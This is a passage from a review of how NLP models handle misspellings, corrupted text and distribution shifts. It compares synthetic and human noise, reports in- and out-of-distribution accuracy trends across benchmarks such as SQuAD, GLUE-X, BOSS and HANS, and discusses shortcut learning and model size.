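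The effect of misspellings depends on which words are misspelled. Misspelling all the conjunctions, pronouns and articles in a set of questions lowered BERT's F1 score by 6.7 points, while misspelling all the nouns and adjectives lowered it by 11.7.

Corrupting whole words causes a different problem, because it can change the correct answer. Adding fog to a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but replacing "funny" with its synonym "strange" could turn praise of a comedy into a complaint. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), three people therefore checked the texts with word-level changes by hand, while the researchers generated spelling errors automatically. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) shows what can happen without such checks. Synonyms reduced a language model's reliability at grading student answers more than typos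 did, but some synonyms had changed the meaning of the answer or broken its grammar, so the model may have been right to mark it down.

It is also hard to compare the strength of different text corruptions. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered Wikipedia text and measured the loss of GPT-2, an early language model. The loss rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. It was 3.92 on clean text, 4.21 with synonyms at a 5% rate and 5.91 with keyboard typos at a 5% rate. But the synonym rate applies to words and the typo rate applies to characters, so a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of containing a typo. Synonyms at a 30% rate gave a loss of 5.43, so typos were still more harmful, but by much less than the results at 5% suggest.

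Text researchers have no shared standard like ImageNet-C. Each study programs its own corruptions, and small differences between the programs make the results hard to compare, according to the paper documenting *perturber* (2026). This software library was created in response to the problem and includes 68 kinds of text perturbation.

The word "noise" causes further confusion because it can also refer to wrong labels in the training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped some of the positive and negative labels in two sets of film reviews without changing the texts. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the average accuracy of pretrained transformers fell from 94.3% to 80.4%, while that of LSTMs fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. This shows that the transformers have a weakness in learning from wrong labels, which doesn't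 contradict evidence that they cope better with misspelled or unfamiliar texts.

### Artificial and human errors in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether training on artificial errors prepares a translation system for human ones. They used transcripts of talks, translated from French, German and Czech into English. Their artificial errors swapped two letters ("noise" became "nosie"), scrambled the middle of the word ("nisoe") or all of it ("iones"), or replaced a letter with a neighbouring key ("noide"). They collected human errors from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners, and replaced each word in the test text with a human misspelling if they had one. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and half in the Czech test.

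The table gives results for a French system that builds its representation of each word from its letters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Errors in the training text | BLEU, clean text | BLEU, keyboard errors | BLEU, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Fully scrambled words and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
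| Human | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on artificial keyboard errors almost completely solved the problem of keyboard errors but did nothing for human ones, and vice versa. In a sample of about 40 human errors in German, 34% were spellings based on the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omitted letters. None of the artificial errors imitated either kind.

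*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported a better result. Training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points that systems lost to human misspellings. Inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used, were among the most helpful errors. The wider range of errors may explain the better result.

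However, both studies put human errors into otherwise clean text, so even their "natural" noise is a corruption and not a natural shift. The 2019 study also tested its systems on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments with their original slang, spelling and punctuation. Training on artificial errors had no significant effect there. This resembles the vision result, but it comes from a single dataset.

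### Typed, spoken and translated questions

Ravichander and colleagues compared artificial errors with more realistic ones in extractive question answering. They altered only the questions in 1,190 SQuAD examples, as if each had been entered through a keyboard, a speech recognizer or a translation program. For the realistic versions, people retyped the questions without seeing the text they typed, read them aloud, or translated them into other languages for a program to translate back. For the artificial versions, software did every step.

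The table shows F1 scores for BERT, RoBERTa and an older system called BiDAF. The translated questions went through German.

| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Keyboard, artificial | 57.8 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Keyboard, human | 68.3 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Speech, artificial | 66.4 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Speech, human | 57.6 | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Translation, artificial | 68.0 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
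| Translation, human | 66.9 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Artificial typos lowered BERT's F1 score far more than human ones did, mostly because there were more of them. They affected about 24% of the words, compared with 7% when people retyped the questions. For each percentage point of wrong words, BERT lost 0.46 points of F1 with artificial typos and 0.38 with human ones. The artificial speech test, by contrast, was too easy. The recognizer made nearly twice as many mistakes with human voices as with a computer's clear pronunciation. Some of its mistakes produced normal English with the wrong meaning, as when "Lama" became "llama".

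The researchers found that the models ranked in the same order under every kind of noise, and suggested that artificial errors could help people choose a model when realistic data are unavailable. But that order mostly follows accuracy on the original questions. Comparing BERT and RoBERTa is more informative because they were almost equally accurate without errors, and RoBERTa did better on all six altered sets. This is a hint that resistance to artificial and realistic errors can go together, but it comes from only one pair of models.

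Training on artificial errors also helped with realistic ones. It raised BERT's score on human speech from 67.1 to 75.9 and lowered its score on the original questions by 0.8 points. Much of the benefit probably came from learning to do without punctuation, which speech recognizers leave out and the artificial speech data also lacked. Just adding a question mark to the end of each transcript raised the score of a BERT model trained without artificial errors by 6.5 points. BERT gained only 0.6 points on human typing, which the artificial errors matched less closely.

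### Typing errors and larger language models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, extended such tests to 30 language models that answered from examples in the prompt. It applied several mild changes to each input, such as common misspellings and different capitalization, and scored the model on the worst result. More accurate models were usually more robust by this measure, but there were exceptions. The score of TNLG v2, which has 530 billion parameters, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories. On film reviews, many models lost very little.

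A worst-case score is much stricter than an average such as the mCE. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five versions of a question correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time. The large drop for TNLG v2 therefore doesn't mean that a typical typo would halve its score.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, inserted spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history into test sentences. They fine-tuned models of several sizes, including five versions of Google's mT5. The table shows the models' accuracy on English natural language inference with and without misspellings in about 14% of the words. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the ratio of right to wrong answers with misspellings divided by the ratio without them.

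| mT5 parameters | Clean (%) | With errors (%) | Loss (points) | Change in right-to-wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 73.9 | 65.8 | 8.1 | × 0.68 |
| 580 million | 84.5 | 74.3 | 10.2 | × 0.53 |
| 1 billion | 88.8 | 80.4 | 8.4 | × 0.52 |
| 3 billion | 90.1 | 83.1 | 7.0 | × 0.54 |
| 13 billion | 91.3 | 86.0 | 5.3 | × 0.59 |

The loss in points nearly halved between 580 million and 13 billion parameters, but the ratio in the last column barely changed. So most of the larger models' apparent robustness is what we would expect from their higher accuracy on clean text. They are still the better choice for misspelled text, because they get more of it right.

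The same caution applies to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model (1 billion parameters) lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest (12 billion) lost 3.7%. But the small model started from a far lower score, and both lost about 2.3 points. In the Qwen family, the relative loss was 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest model, and 8.2% for the one in between.

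*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives better evidence that size itself helps. It used only questions that the models had answered correctly without typos, so every model started at 100% accuracy. As the number of typos rose to 16, the larger models kept more of their accuracy. However, even before typos were added, the larger models may have been further from making a mistake on those questions.

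Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of typos depended heavily on the task. A 10% typo rate hardly affected Qwen's natural language inference, whereas a 70% rate lowered its score on mathematical word problems from about 40 to 27. Accuracy also fell on harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions. One unclear word in a calculation can make every later step wrong, while a sentence pair often contains enough other clues to make up for it.

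The way researchers generate typos also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues designed theirs to imitate human typing, and English-speaking participants judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random ones. On the mathematical problems, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 42.7 with the human-like typos at a 40% rate, 36.2 with typos from Wikipedia and 26.0 with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models tolerate realistic typos better because they saw similar ones in pretraining. But their generator also leaves numbers and number words intact, and the Wikipedia list includes some swaps that change a word's meaning. Either difference could affect the mathematical scores more than the realism of the typos does.

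The models with scores here either have at most 13 billion parameters or come from HELM, whose models date from 2022 or earlier. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about how today's leading models handle typos.

### Has anyone tested the link in text?

No study seems to have measured, as was done in vision, how effective robustness to corruptions correlates with effective robustness to natural shifts across many language models. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, called for more work to connect the two, but later large studies have mostly covered one or the other. Awadalla and colleagues tested question-answering models only on natural shifts. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) left out synthetic shifts because they do not represent robustness "in the wild". HELM measured corruptions but not distribution shifts, which would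 have required information about the models' training data.

In the closest test, *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022), Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues trained BERT in five ways to answer questions from Google searches. They measured exact match on similar questions, on six other datasets (including biomedical articles and school textbooks), and on the original questions with altered characters or words.

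| Training method | ID | OOD | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| Five more datasets | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Added copies with altered questions | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Correction for known biases | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the hardest 10% of examples | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Adding datasets raised the OOD score by 9.8 points but raised the score on altered questions by only 1.4, about the same as the gain in the ID score. Training on altered copies helped slightly with altered questions and not at all with other datasets. Both results fit the weak link in vision between resistance to artificial corruptions and resistance to natural shifts. Only the last method changed both scores greatly, by making the model worse at everything.

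In natural language inference, the same filtering raised average OOD accuracy from 61.7% to 65.8% and cut accuracy on altered sentences from 79.7% to 64.3%. Gokhale and colleagues concluded that filtering harms robustness, but it also cut ID accuracy from 89.6% to 62.6%, so the altered sentences caused no further loss. Several of the OOD tests in this task were also artificial, so the results are weaker evidence about natural shifts than those from the question-answering experiment.

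They reported a clear positive correlation between OOD accuracy and resistance to attacks, but only for images of handwritten digits, and only by varying the amount of training data. More data usually improves ID accuracy too, which could raise both scores even if they aren't directly linked. Taori and colleagues removed the influence of ID accuracy before calculating their correlation of 0.24, and a text study would have to do the same.

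## Does accuracy on familiar text predict accuracy on unfamiliar text?

For ordinary image classifiers, in-distribution accuracy closely predicts out-of-distribution accuracy under many natural shifts. Language models show a similar trend when the form of the task stays the same and only the source of the text changes. On test sets that researchers chose or wrote to be difficult, the trend can bend or even reverse, and the reasons are still uncertain.

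### New passages for SQuAD

The cleanest evidence comes from a 2020 study in which Miller and colleagues collected new SQuAD-style questions, varying only the source of the passages. They reused SQuAD's interface, instructions and worker requirements, adjusted the pay for inflation, and matched the lengths of the passages. One crowdworker wrote up to five questions about each passage, and at least two others answered each question. They collected nearly 8,000 questions about new Wikipedia articles and about 10,000 each about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

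They then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's leaderboard on all four sets. The new questions might have been harder, so graduate students and postdocs on the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training examples. The table gives the slope and R² of the straight line that best fits the systems' new F1 scores against their original ones.

| Source of passages | Average drop, systems (F1) | Average drop, people (F1) | Slope | R² |
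|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (new articles) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The systems scored much lower on Reddit and Amazon text than on Wikipedia text, but the drops were predictable. The relationship between the scores is about as close as for several natural shifts in vision, so someone who needed a system for product reviews could have chosen well from the Wikipedia scores alone. People's scores fell far less on Reddit and Amazon, which means that most of the systems' losses do not come from unanswerable questions.

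The Amazon results give a real example of a gap that shrinks along the ordinary trend.

| System | SQuAD (F1) | Amazon (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

From SQuAD to Amazon product reviews, BERT-Large's score drops little more than half as much as BiDAF's. On the probit scale, however, BiDAF falls from 0.75 to 0.16 and BERT-Large from 1.45 to 0.87, so both lose just under 0.6. BERT-Large scores much higher than BiDAF on the reviews, but by about as much as its SQuAD score predicts. The linear fit between SQuAD and Amazon scores is also better on this scale, with an R² of 0.94. People are an exception to the trend, since they match XLNet on SQuAD but beat it by more than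 10 points on Amazon.

XLNet, the top system on SQuAD, is an exception in the other direction and shows that a single model can fall far from even a close trend. On the newspaper passages it lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match, far more than XLNet-123, a variant with almost the same SQuAD score. The much larger drop in exact match suggests that XLNet often found roughly the right words but started or ended the answer in the wrong place. Replacing the newspaper's special punctuation characters with plain ones did not solve the problem.

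Miller and colleagues also tried to explain why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder than the newspaper. They sorted the original questions by type of answer, measured each system's score on each type, and calculated what it would score with the new mixture of types. For example, a system that scores 100 on one type and 75 on another averages 87.5 if both are equally common, but 82.5 if the harder type makes up 70% of the questions. For Reddit, this method predicted a drop of only 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. Differences in grammar between the question and the passage predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing flawed questions and answers from the Amazon set barely changed the average score.

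The correlation is weaker under stricter tests. With exact match instead of F1, R² is between 0.82 and 0.85 for the three new sources. It falls to 0.73 for F1 scores on AddSent, an older adversarial test that tries up to five misleading sentences in each passage, one at a time, and counts the system's worst result. Choosing one of these sentences at random raised R² only to 0.79, so targeting each system's weaknesses explains only part of the scatter.

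### A similar trend across eight tasks

The SQuAD results cover a single task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*GLUE-X*, 2023) looked for the trend in eight text classification tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. They fine-tuned 19 models on GLUE's training data and tested them on 15 datasets from elsewhere. For example, they tested models trained on sentences from film reviews on reviews of restaurants and products, and models trained to recognize grammatical sentences on sentences from school English exams.

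Averaged over the eight tasks, the 19 models' scores on familiar (ID) and unfamiliar (OOD) data have a correlation of about 0.96, calculated from the paper's tables. ELECTRA-large had the best average on both (89.2 ID and 74.6 OOD), and the smallest GPT-2 model had the worst (79.3 and 61.2). People averaged 87.1 and 80.1, although their results on three of the tasks were still provisional.

The relationship is weaker than average in two tasks where models decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For MRPC, which uses sentences from news stories, the paper calls the correlation inverse in one place and extremely weak in another, but its tables give a moderate positive correlation of about 0.6. For QQP, which uses questions from Quora, the tables give about 0.7. All 19 models scored between 88.6 and 90.6 on familiar QQP questions, but between 64.8 and 77.2 on the unfamiliar datasets.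 When scores on familiar data are this close, they are of little help in choosing between models. On MRPC, T5-small scored 3.5 points lower than ELECTRA-large on familiar data and 1.7 points higher on unfamiliar data.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with one worked example per label in its prompt. It averaged 78.4 on familiar data and 66.9 on unfamiliar data. The small GPT-2 model scored similarly on familiar data but almost 6 points lower on unfamiliar data, so GPT-3.5 may lie above the trend for fine-tuned models. But the comparison uses samples of 1,000 examples, and the researchers warn that GPT-3.5's training data may have included the test datasets.

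### BOSS and its different shapes

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many supposedly unfamiliar test sets are too easy. When they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, it scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb. They built the BOSS benchmark to be harder, with 20 datasets covering five tasks.

For each task, they picked a large, varied training set and collected possible OOD test sets. They removed candidates that were too similar to the training set, with some exceptions for adversarial datasets, and then favoured those on which the trained model lost the most accuracy. They excluded the SQuAD replication because T5-large's F1 score fell only from 93.1 to 89.0 there. The model scored 63.8, 51.2 and 37.5 on the three sets they chose. Four of the five tasks also include a test set that people or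 programs wrote to fool models.

The researchers then trained models with widely different ID scores by varying the model's size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of weights that training could change. Two of the tasks were named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places, organizations and so on in a text, and toxicity detection, which means identifying abusive comments.

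| Task | Training data | OOD test data | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews | Adversarial sentences, tweets, film reviews | Rising straight line |
| Named entity recognition | Wikipedia | News, legal texts, social media | Rising straight line |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | Tweets, machine-written statements | Rising straight line |
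| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments | AdvCivil (altered comments) | Falling lines |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | Bent line, flat and then steep |
| NLI | MNLI (written and spoken English) | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | V shape |

The straight lines are flatter than the line of equal scores, so the gap grows as ID accuracy rises, whereas in the SQuAD result it shrank on Reddit and Amazon. The sentiment results form two lines, a flatter one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger models. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the patterns clearer, so the trends look more regular in the plots than they were.

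BOSS doesn't contradict the SQuAD replication, because its designers left out mild shifts, the kind on which the SQuAD trend is so regular. This also means we can't use its results to estimate how often natural shifts in text produce a bent or V-shaped trend.

### Learning a shortcut before the task

Yuan and colleagues suggest that these shapes depend on when a model learns spurious correlations and when it learns the task itself. In NLI, for example, a model can learn the shortcut of answering that the hypothesis follows from the premise whenever the two share many words.

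Imagine a task with two possible answers and a shortcut that gives the right one for 80% of familiar examples. A model starts by guessing, then learns the shortcut, and finally learns the task. The table shows the model's accuracy on two kinds of unfamiliar text, one where the shortcut is right half the time and one where it is right 20% of the time.

| What the model has learned | Familiar text (%) | Unfamiliar text, useless shortcut (%) | Unfamiliar text, misleading shortcut (%) |
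|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The shortcut | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| The task | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A shortcut that is useless on OOD data produces the bent line seen in question answering. While the model learns the shortcut, ID accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and OOD accuracy stays at 50%. After that, OOD accuracy rises 2.5 points for each further point of ID accuracy. A shortcut that is misleading on OOD data produces the V shape seen in NLI, because OOD accuracy falls to 20% before it recovers. If the model never learns more than the shortcut, OOD accuracy only falls. This could explain the results on AdvCivil, whose 823 examples include comments with added typos and distracting sentences. Models may have relied increasingly on cues in the original comments that these changes removed.

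Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text falls on a straight line if the model learns the shortcut and the task together, or if the shortcut works equally well on the new text. In the second case, a model can do well on unfamiliar text without having learned the task. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets share shortcuts, and that some out-of-distribution test sets were worse than a simple in-distribution test at revealing how robust a model was to shortcuts.

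The explanation fits the shapes of the plots, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it. They drew it from earlier studies of shortcut learning and of language models that get worse before they get better, and did not measure which clues their models used. Their plots also mix models of different sizes and with different amounts of data, whereas the explanation concerns the order in which a model learns during training. A direct test would follow one model through training and separately score the examples where the shortcut helps and those where it misleads.

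Some of the V shapes may also have simpler causes. On ANLI, the models' accuracy ranged only from about 28% to 38%, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so that V mostly shows models moving from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The V for WANLI is better evidence because accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 60%.

For question answering, the bend could partly come from plotting raw scores. Suppose the true relation is a straight line on the logit scale:

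logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 2.5.

This line passes close to T5-large's actual scores of 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA. It gives OOD scores of about 8 at an ID score of 50, 25 at 80 and 52 at 93. On the raw scale, each additional ID point corresponds to about 0.6 more OOD points between 50 and 80, but about 2.1 more between 80 and 93. A plot of raw scores would show a smooth curve that two straight lines could fit fairly well, even though nothing special happens where the lines meet. But a change of scale cannot turn a rising line into a falling one, so the V shapes and AdvCivil need another explanation.

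### The bend in text and the knee on ImageNet-A

The bent lines resemble the "knee" on ImageNet-A, where accuracy stays near chance for models up to ResNet-50's level on ImageNet and then rises rapidly. The knee comes from selecting photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so explaining it doesn't require a change in how models learn.

AdversarialQA is the closest equivalent to ImageNet-A in BOSS. People wrote its questions to fool particular question-answering models, so similar models should do poorly on them almost by design, while a better model could catch up quickly. But SearchQA has the sharpest bend of the three, and its questions come from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so selection against existing models cannot be the only cause. BOSS also selected datasets using T5-large's losses, but this selection was much coarser than ImageNet-A's because it kept or rejected whole datasets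 instead of single examples.

Taori and colleagues cite an earlier example from text. SWAG, a test of common-sense inference, was filtered to be difficult for the models of the time. The best model scored 59% when SWAG came out, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. A large drop on a filtered test set may show only that its questions match the weaknesses of current models, which the next model may not have.

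### Equal accuracy, unequal results

HANS, a synthetic NLI test, allows a more direct check of the shortcut explanation. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half of the hypotheses follow from the premise, as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". The other half don't, as when the hypothesis reverses who visited whom. A model that relies on shared words will say that every hypothesis follows, and so will get the second half wrong.

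In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three models on MNLI and tested them on both halves. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS, hypothesis follows (%) | HANS, hypothesis doesn't follow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.1 | 97.3 | 9.6 |
| BERT | 84.3 | 97.7 | 32.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.5 | 98.7 | 50.1 |

RoBERTa is only 5.4 points better than DistilBERT on MNLI, but about 40 points better on the pairs where the shortcut fails. We would expect this if the last gains in accuracy on familiar text came from learning the task. But the comparison includes only three models, and differences in their pretraining could also explain the gap.

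Another experiment by Delbari and Pilehvar gives less support to the idea that word overlap in the training data causes the errors. They removed MNLI examples until all three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap, so that overlap no longer predicted the label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on pairs where it does. Overall accuracy changed little, from 65.0% to 63.9%. The model predicted less often that the hypothesis follows, but it got no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. The test isn't decisive, because balancing the labels also reduced the training set from 392,000 to 235,000 examples.

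Training the same model again can also change its OOD accuracy. BERT's MNLI accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs with different random starting values, but its HANS accuracy was 67.6% in one run and 52.8% in another. ID accuracy cannot predict a difference between models whose ID accuracy is practically the same, so a single run is weak evidence for any claim about performance on a test like HANS.

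Delbari and Pilehvar argue that the instability comes from the model's last step. BERT first turns each sentence pair into a vector h, and a small classifier then turns h into a label. They froze the part that produces h and trained a new linear classifier on it, which chooses the label k with the highest value of

Wₖh + bₖ,

where the weights Wₖ and bₖ are fitted to examples from the unfamiliar dataset itself. This new classifier was about 95% accurate on HANS for both the good run and the bad one. On a set of NLI questions about numbers, it raised BERT's accuracy from 42.6% to 97.4%. With randomly shuffled labels, it reached only 51.5%, so it was not just memorizing examples.

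The information needed for the right answer was present in h, but the original classifier didn't use it. This doesn't mean that the model generalized, since the new classifier needed labelled examples from the unfamiliar dataset. HANS is also synthetic, so its examples resemble each other and may be easy to separate. The result was different for PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions designed to defeat reliance on shared words. When BERT had learned from QQP, a new classifier trained on PAWS reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels.

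### Evidence from larger language models

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied whether a model that does better on one unfamiliar dataset than its ID accuracy predicts also does so on others. They used models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters from two openly available families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, an NLI dataset based on photo captions, and repeatedly tested it during training on seven other datasets.

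For each dataset and stage of training, the researchers calculated a version of effective robustness whose baseline comes from the model's own training runs instead of from many different models. They then correlated these values for each pair of datasets. Consistently positive correlations would mean that a model unusually robust to one shift tends to be robust to others.

They found no such pattern. The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its sign could differ between models for the same pair. It did not become stronger with model size. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models had similar scores on SNLI (96.1% and 98.0%) but differed much more on other datasets. OPT scored higher on SciTail, a dataset of science questions (76.8% against 60.7%), but on PAWS it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while OLMo 2 scored 69.6%.

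These correlations are less informative than those across independently trained models. Successive stages of one training run are similar, so strong positive or negative correlations can easily arise by chance. OPT's OOD accuracy also fluctuated during training, which adds noise. Boglioni and colleagues' advice to use more than one unfamiliar test set before claiming that a model generalizes well is still sound.

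ID and OOD accuracy can also move in opposite directions when developers fine-tune a large language model. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found that fine-tuning on NLI raised ID accuracy but greatly lowered OOD accuracy. The two may still rise together across models fine-tuned in the same way, as in GLUE-X. But this finding means a better score on the fine-tuning task is not enough reason to prefer the fine-tuned model for other text.

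## Do larger models and other architectures make text models more robust?

Larger text models are usually more accurate on unfamiliar text, but mostly by about as much as their in-distribution accuracy predicts. An influential 2020 study presented this as a difference between language and vision. Much of the apparent difference arose because researchers in the two fields had tested different kinds of shift.

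### Pretrained transformers and older text models

In that study, Hendrycks and colleagues tested thirteen models on seven datasets. Four of these contain film, restaurant or product reviews, and a fifth contains NLI pairs from telephone conversations, letters and face-to-face conversations. The sixth, ReCoRD, tests reading comprehension on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the seventh, STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The model's score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. To create a shift, the researchers either split a dataset by source or paired two similar datasets.

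The simplest model was a bag of words, which ignores word order. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe, which are collections of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. Each of these models averaged the vectors, read them in sequence with an LSTM, or slid filters over them with a convolutional network. The pretrained transformers included BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. Pretraining shapes the whole network in these transformers, rather than supplying only the word vectors as it does for the six models above.

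The table shows two of the shifts. The older models here use word2vec.

| Model | Photo captions (ID) | Video captions (OOD) | Long film reviews (ID) | Short film reviews (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 61.4 | 11.3 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| LSTM | 75.7 | 38.3 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network | 81.8 | 62.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

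On sentence similarity, the LSTM lost more than 37 points when the captions came from videos instead of photos, while RoBERTa gained slightly. The film reviews give a fairer comparison because the models' ID scores are closer. BERT Base was only 0.8 points more accurate than the convolutional network on long reviews but 4.6 points more accurate on short ones, so its higher ID accuracy probably doesn't explain its whole advantage on short reviews.

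The transformer design may not explain it either. The study included no transformer without pretraining, so its results cannot separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of pretraining text is not a sufficient explanation, because GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

The LSTMs and convolutional networks allow a cleaner test of architecture because both used the same word vectors. The convolutional network lost less performance than the LSTM in eleven of twelve comparisons across the sentence-similarity and film-review shifts. Their in-distribution scores were usually within three points of each other, so architecture seems to have mattered among these older models.

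Neither architecture nor pretraining made much difference on easy shifts. When the type of restaurant changed, a convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 0.7 points on average and BERT Base lost 0.8.

### BERT at two sizes

BERT Base has about 110 million parameters and BERT Large about 340 million, and both had the same kind of pretraining. The table gives their ID and OOD scores, and those of the smaller DistilBERT where Hendrycks and colleagues report them. The last row is an average over all twelve pairs of restaurant cuisines.

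| Training text and test text | DistilBERT | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions, video captions | – | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 |
| Video captions, photo captions | – | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 |
| Headlines, news sentences | – | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 |
| News sentences, headlines | – | 78.8 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 71.7 |
| CNN, Daily Mail | 45.0 → 34.8 | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 |
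| Daily Mail, CNN | 36.7 → 43.9 | 48.2 → 51.8 | 61.2 → 65.5 |
| Short film reviews, long ones | – | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 |
| Long film reviews, short ones | – | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 |
| Telephone, letters | 77.5 → 75.6 | 81.4 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Telephone, face-to-face | 77.5 → 76.0 | 81.4 → 80.8 | 84.0 → 83.2 |
| One cuisine, another | 91.1 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 90.5 | 91.8 → 90.9 |

In this table, wherever both BERT models lost accuracy, BERT Large lost at least as much as BERT Base. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that larger models do not narrow the generalization gap in text. Their main evidence for the claim is a graph that compares two BERT and four ALBERT models on only one shift, from short film reviews to long ones.

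The gap is also a poor basis for choosing a model. BERT Large had a higher OOD score than BERT Base in nine of the eleven rows. When both were trained on CNN articles, BERT Large's gap was 0.9 points wider, but its accuracy on the Daily Mail questions was 13.1 percentage points higher.

The exceptions are the two shifts between headlines and news sentences, where BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base on the unfamiliar text. The larger model may generalize worse there, or its training may have been unstable. Liu and colleagues suspect that instability lowered BERT Large's robustness in some of their own experiments with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

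The NLI and restaurant results provide little evidence about whether size improves robustness. The gaps are close to zero for both models, so the larger model had almost no gap to reduce.

### Is text really different from images?

Hendrycks and colleagues cited three vision papers for the claim that larger models reduce the gap in image classification. None of them tested the kind of shift used in the text experiments:

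- The ImageNet-C paper tested artificial corruptions.
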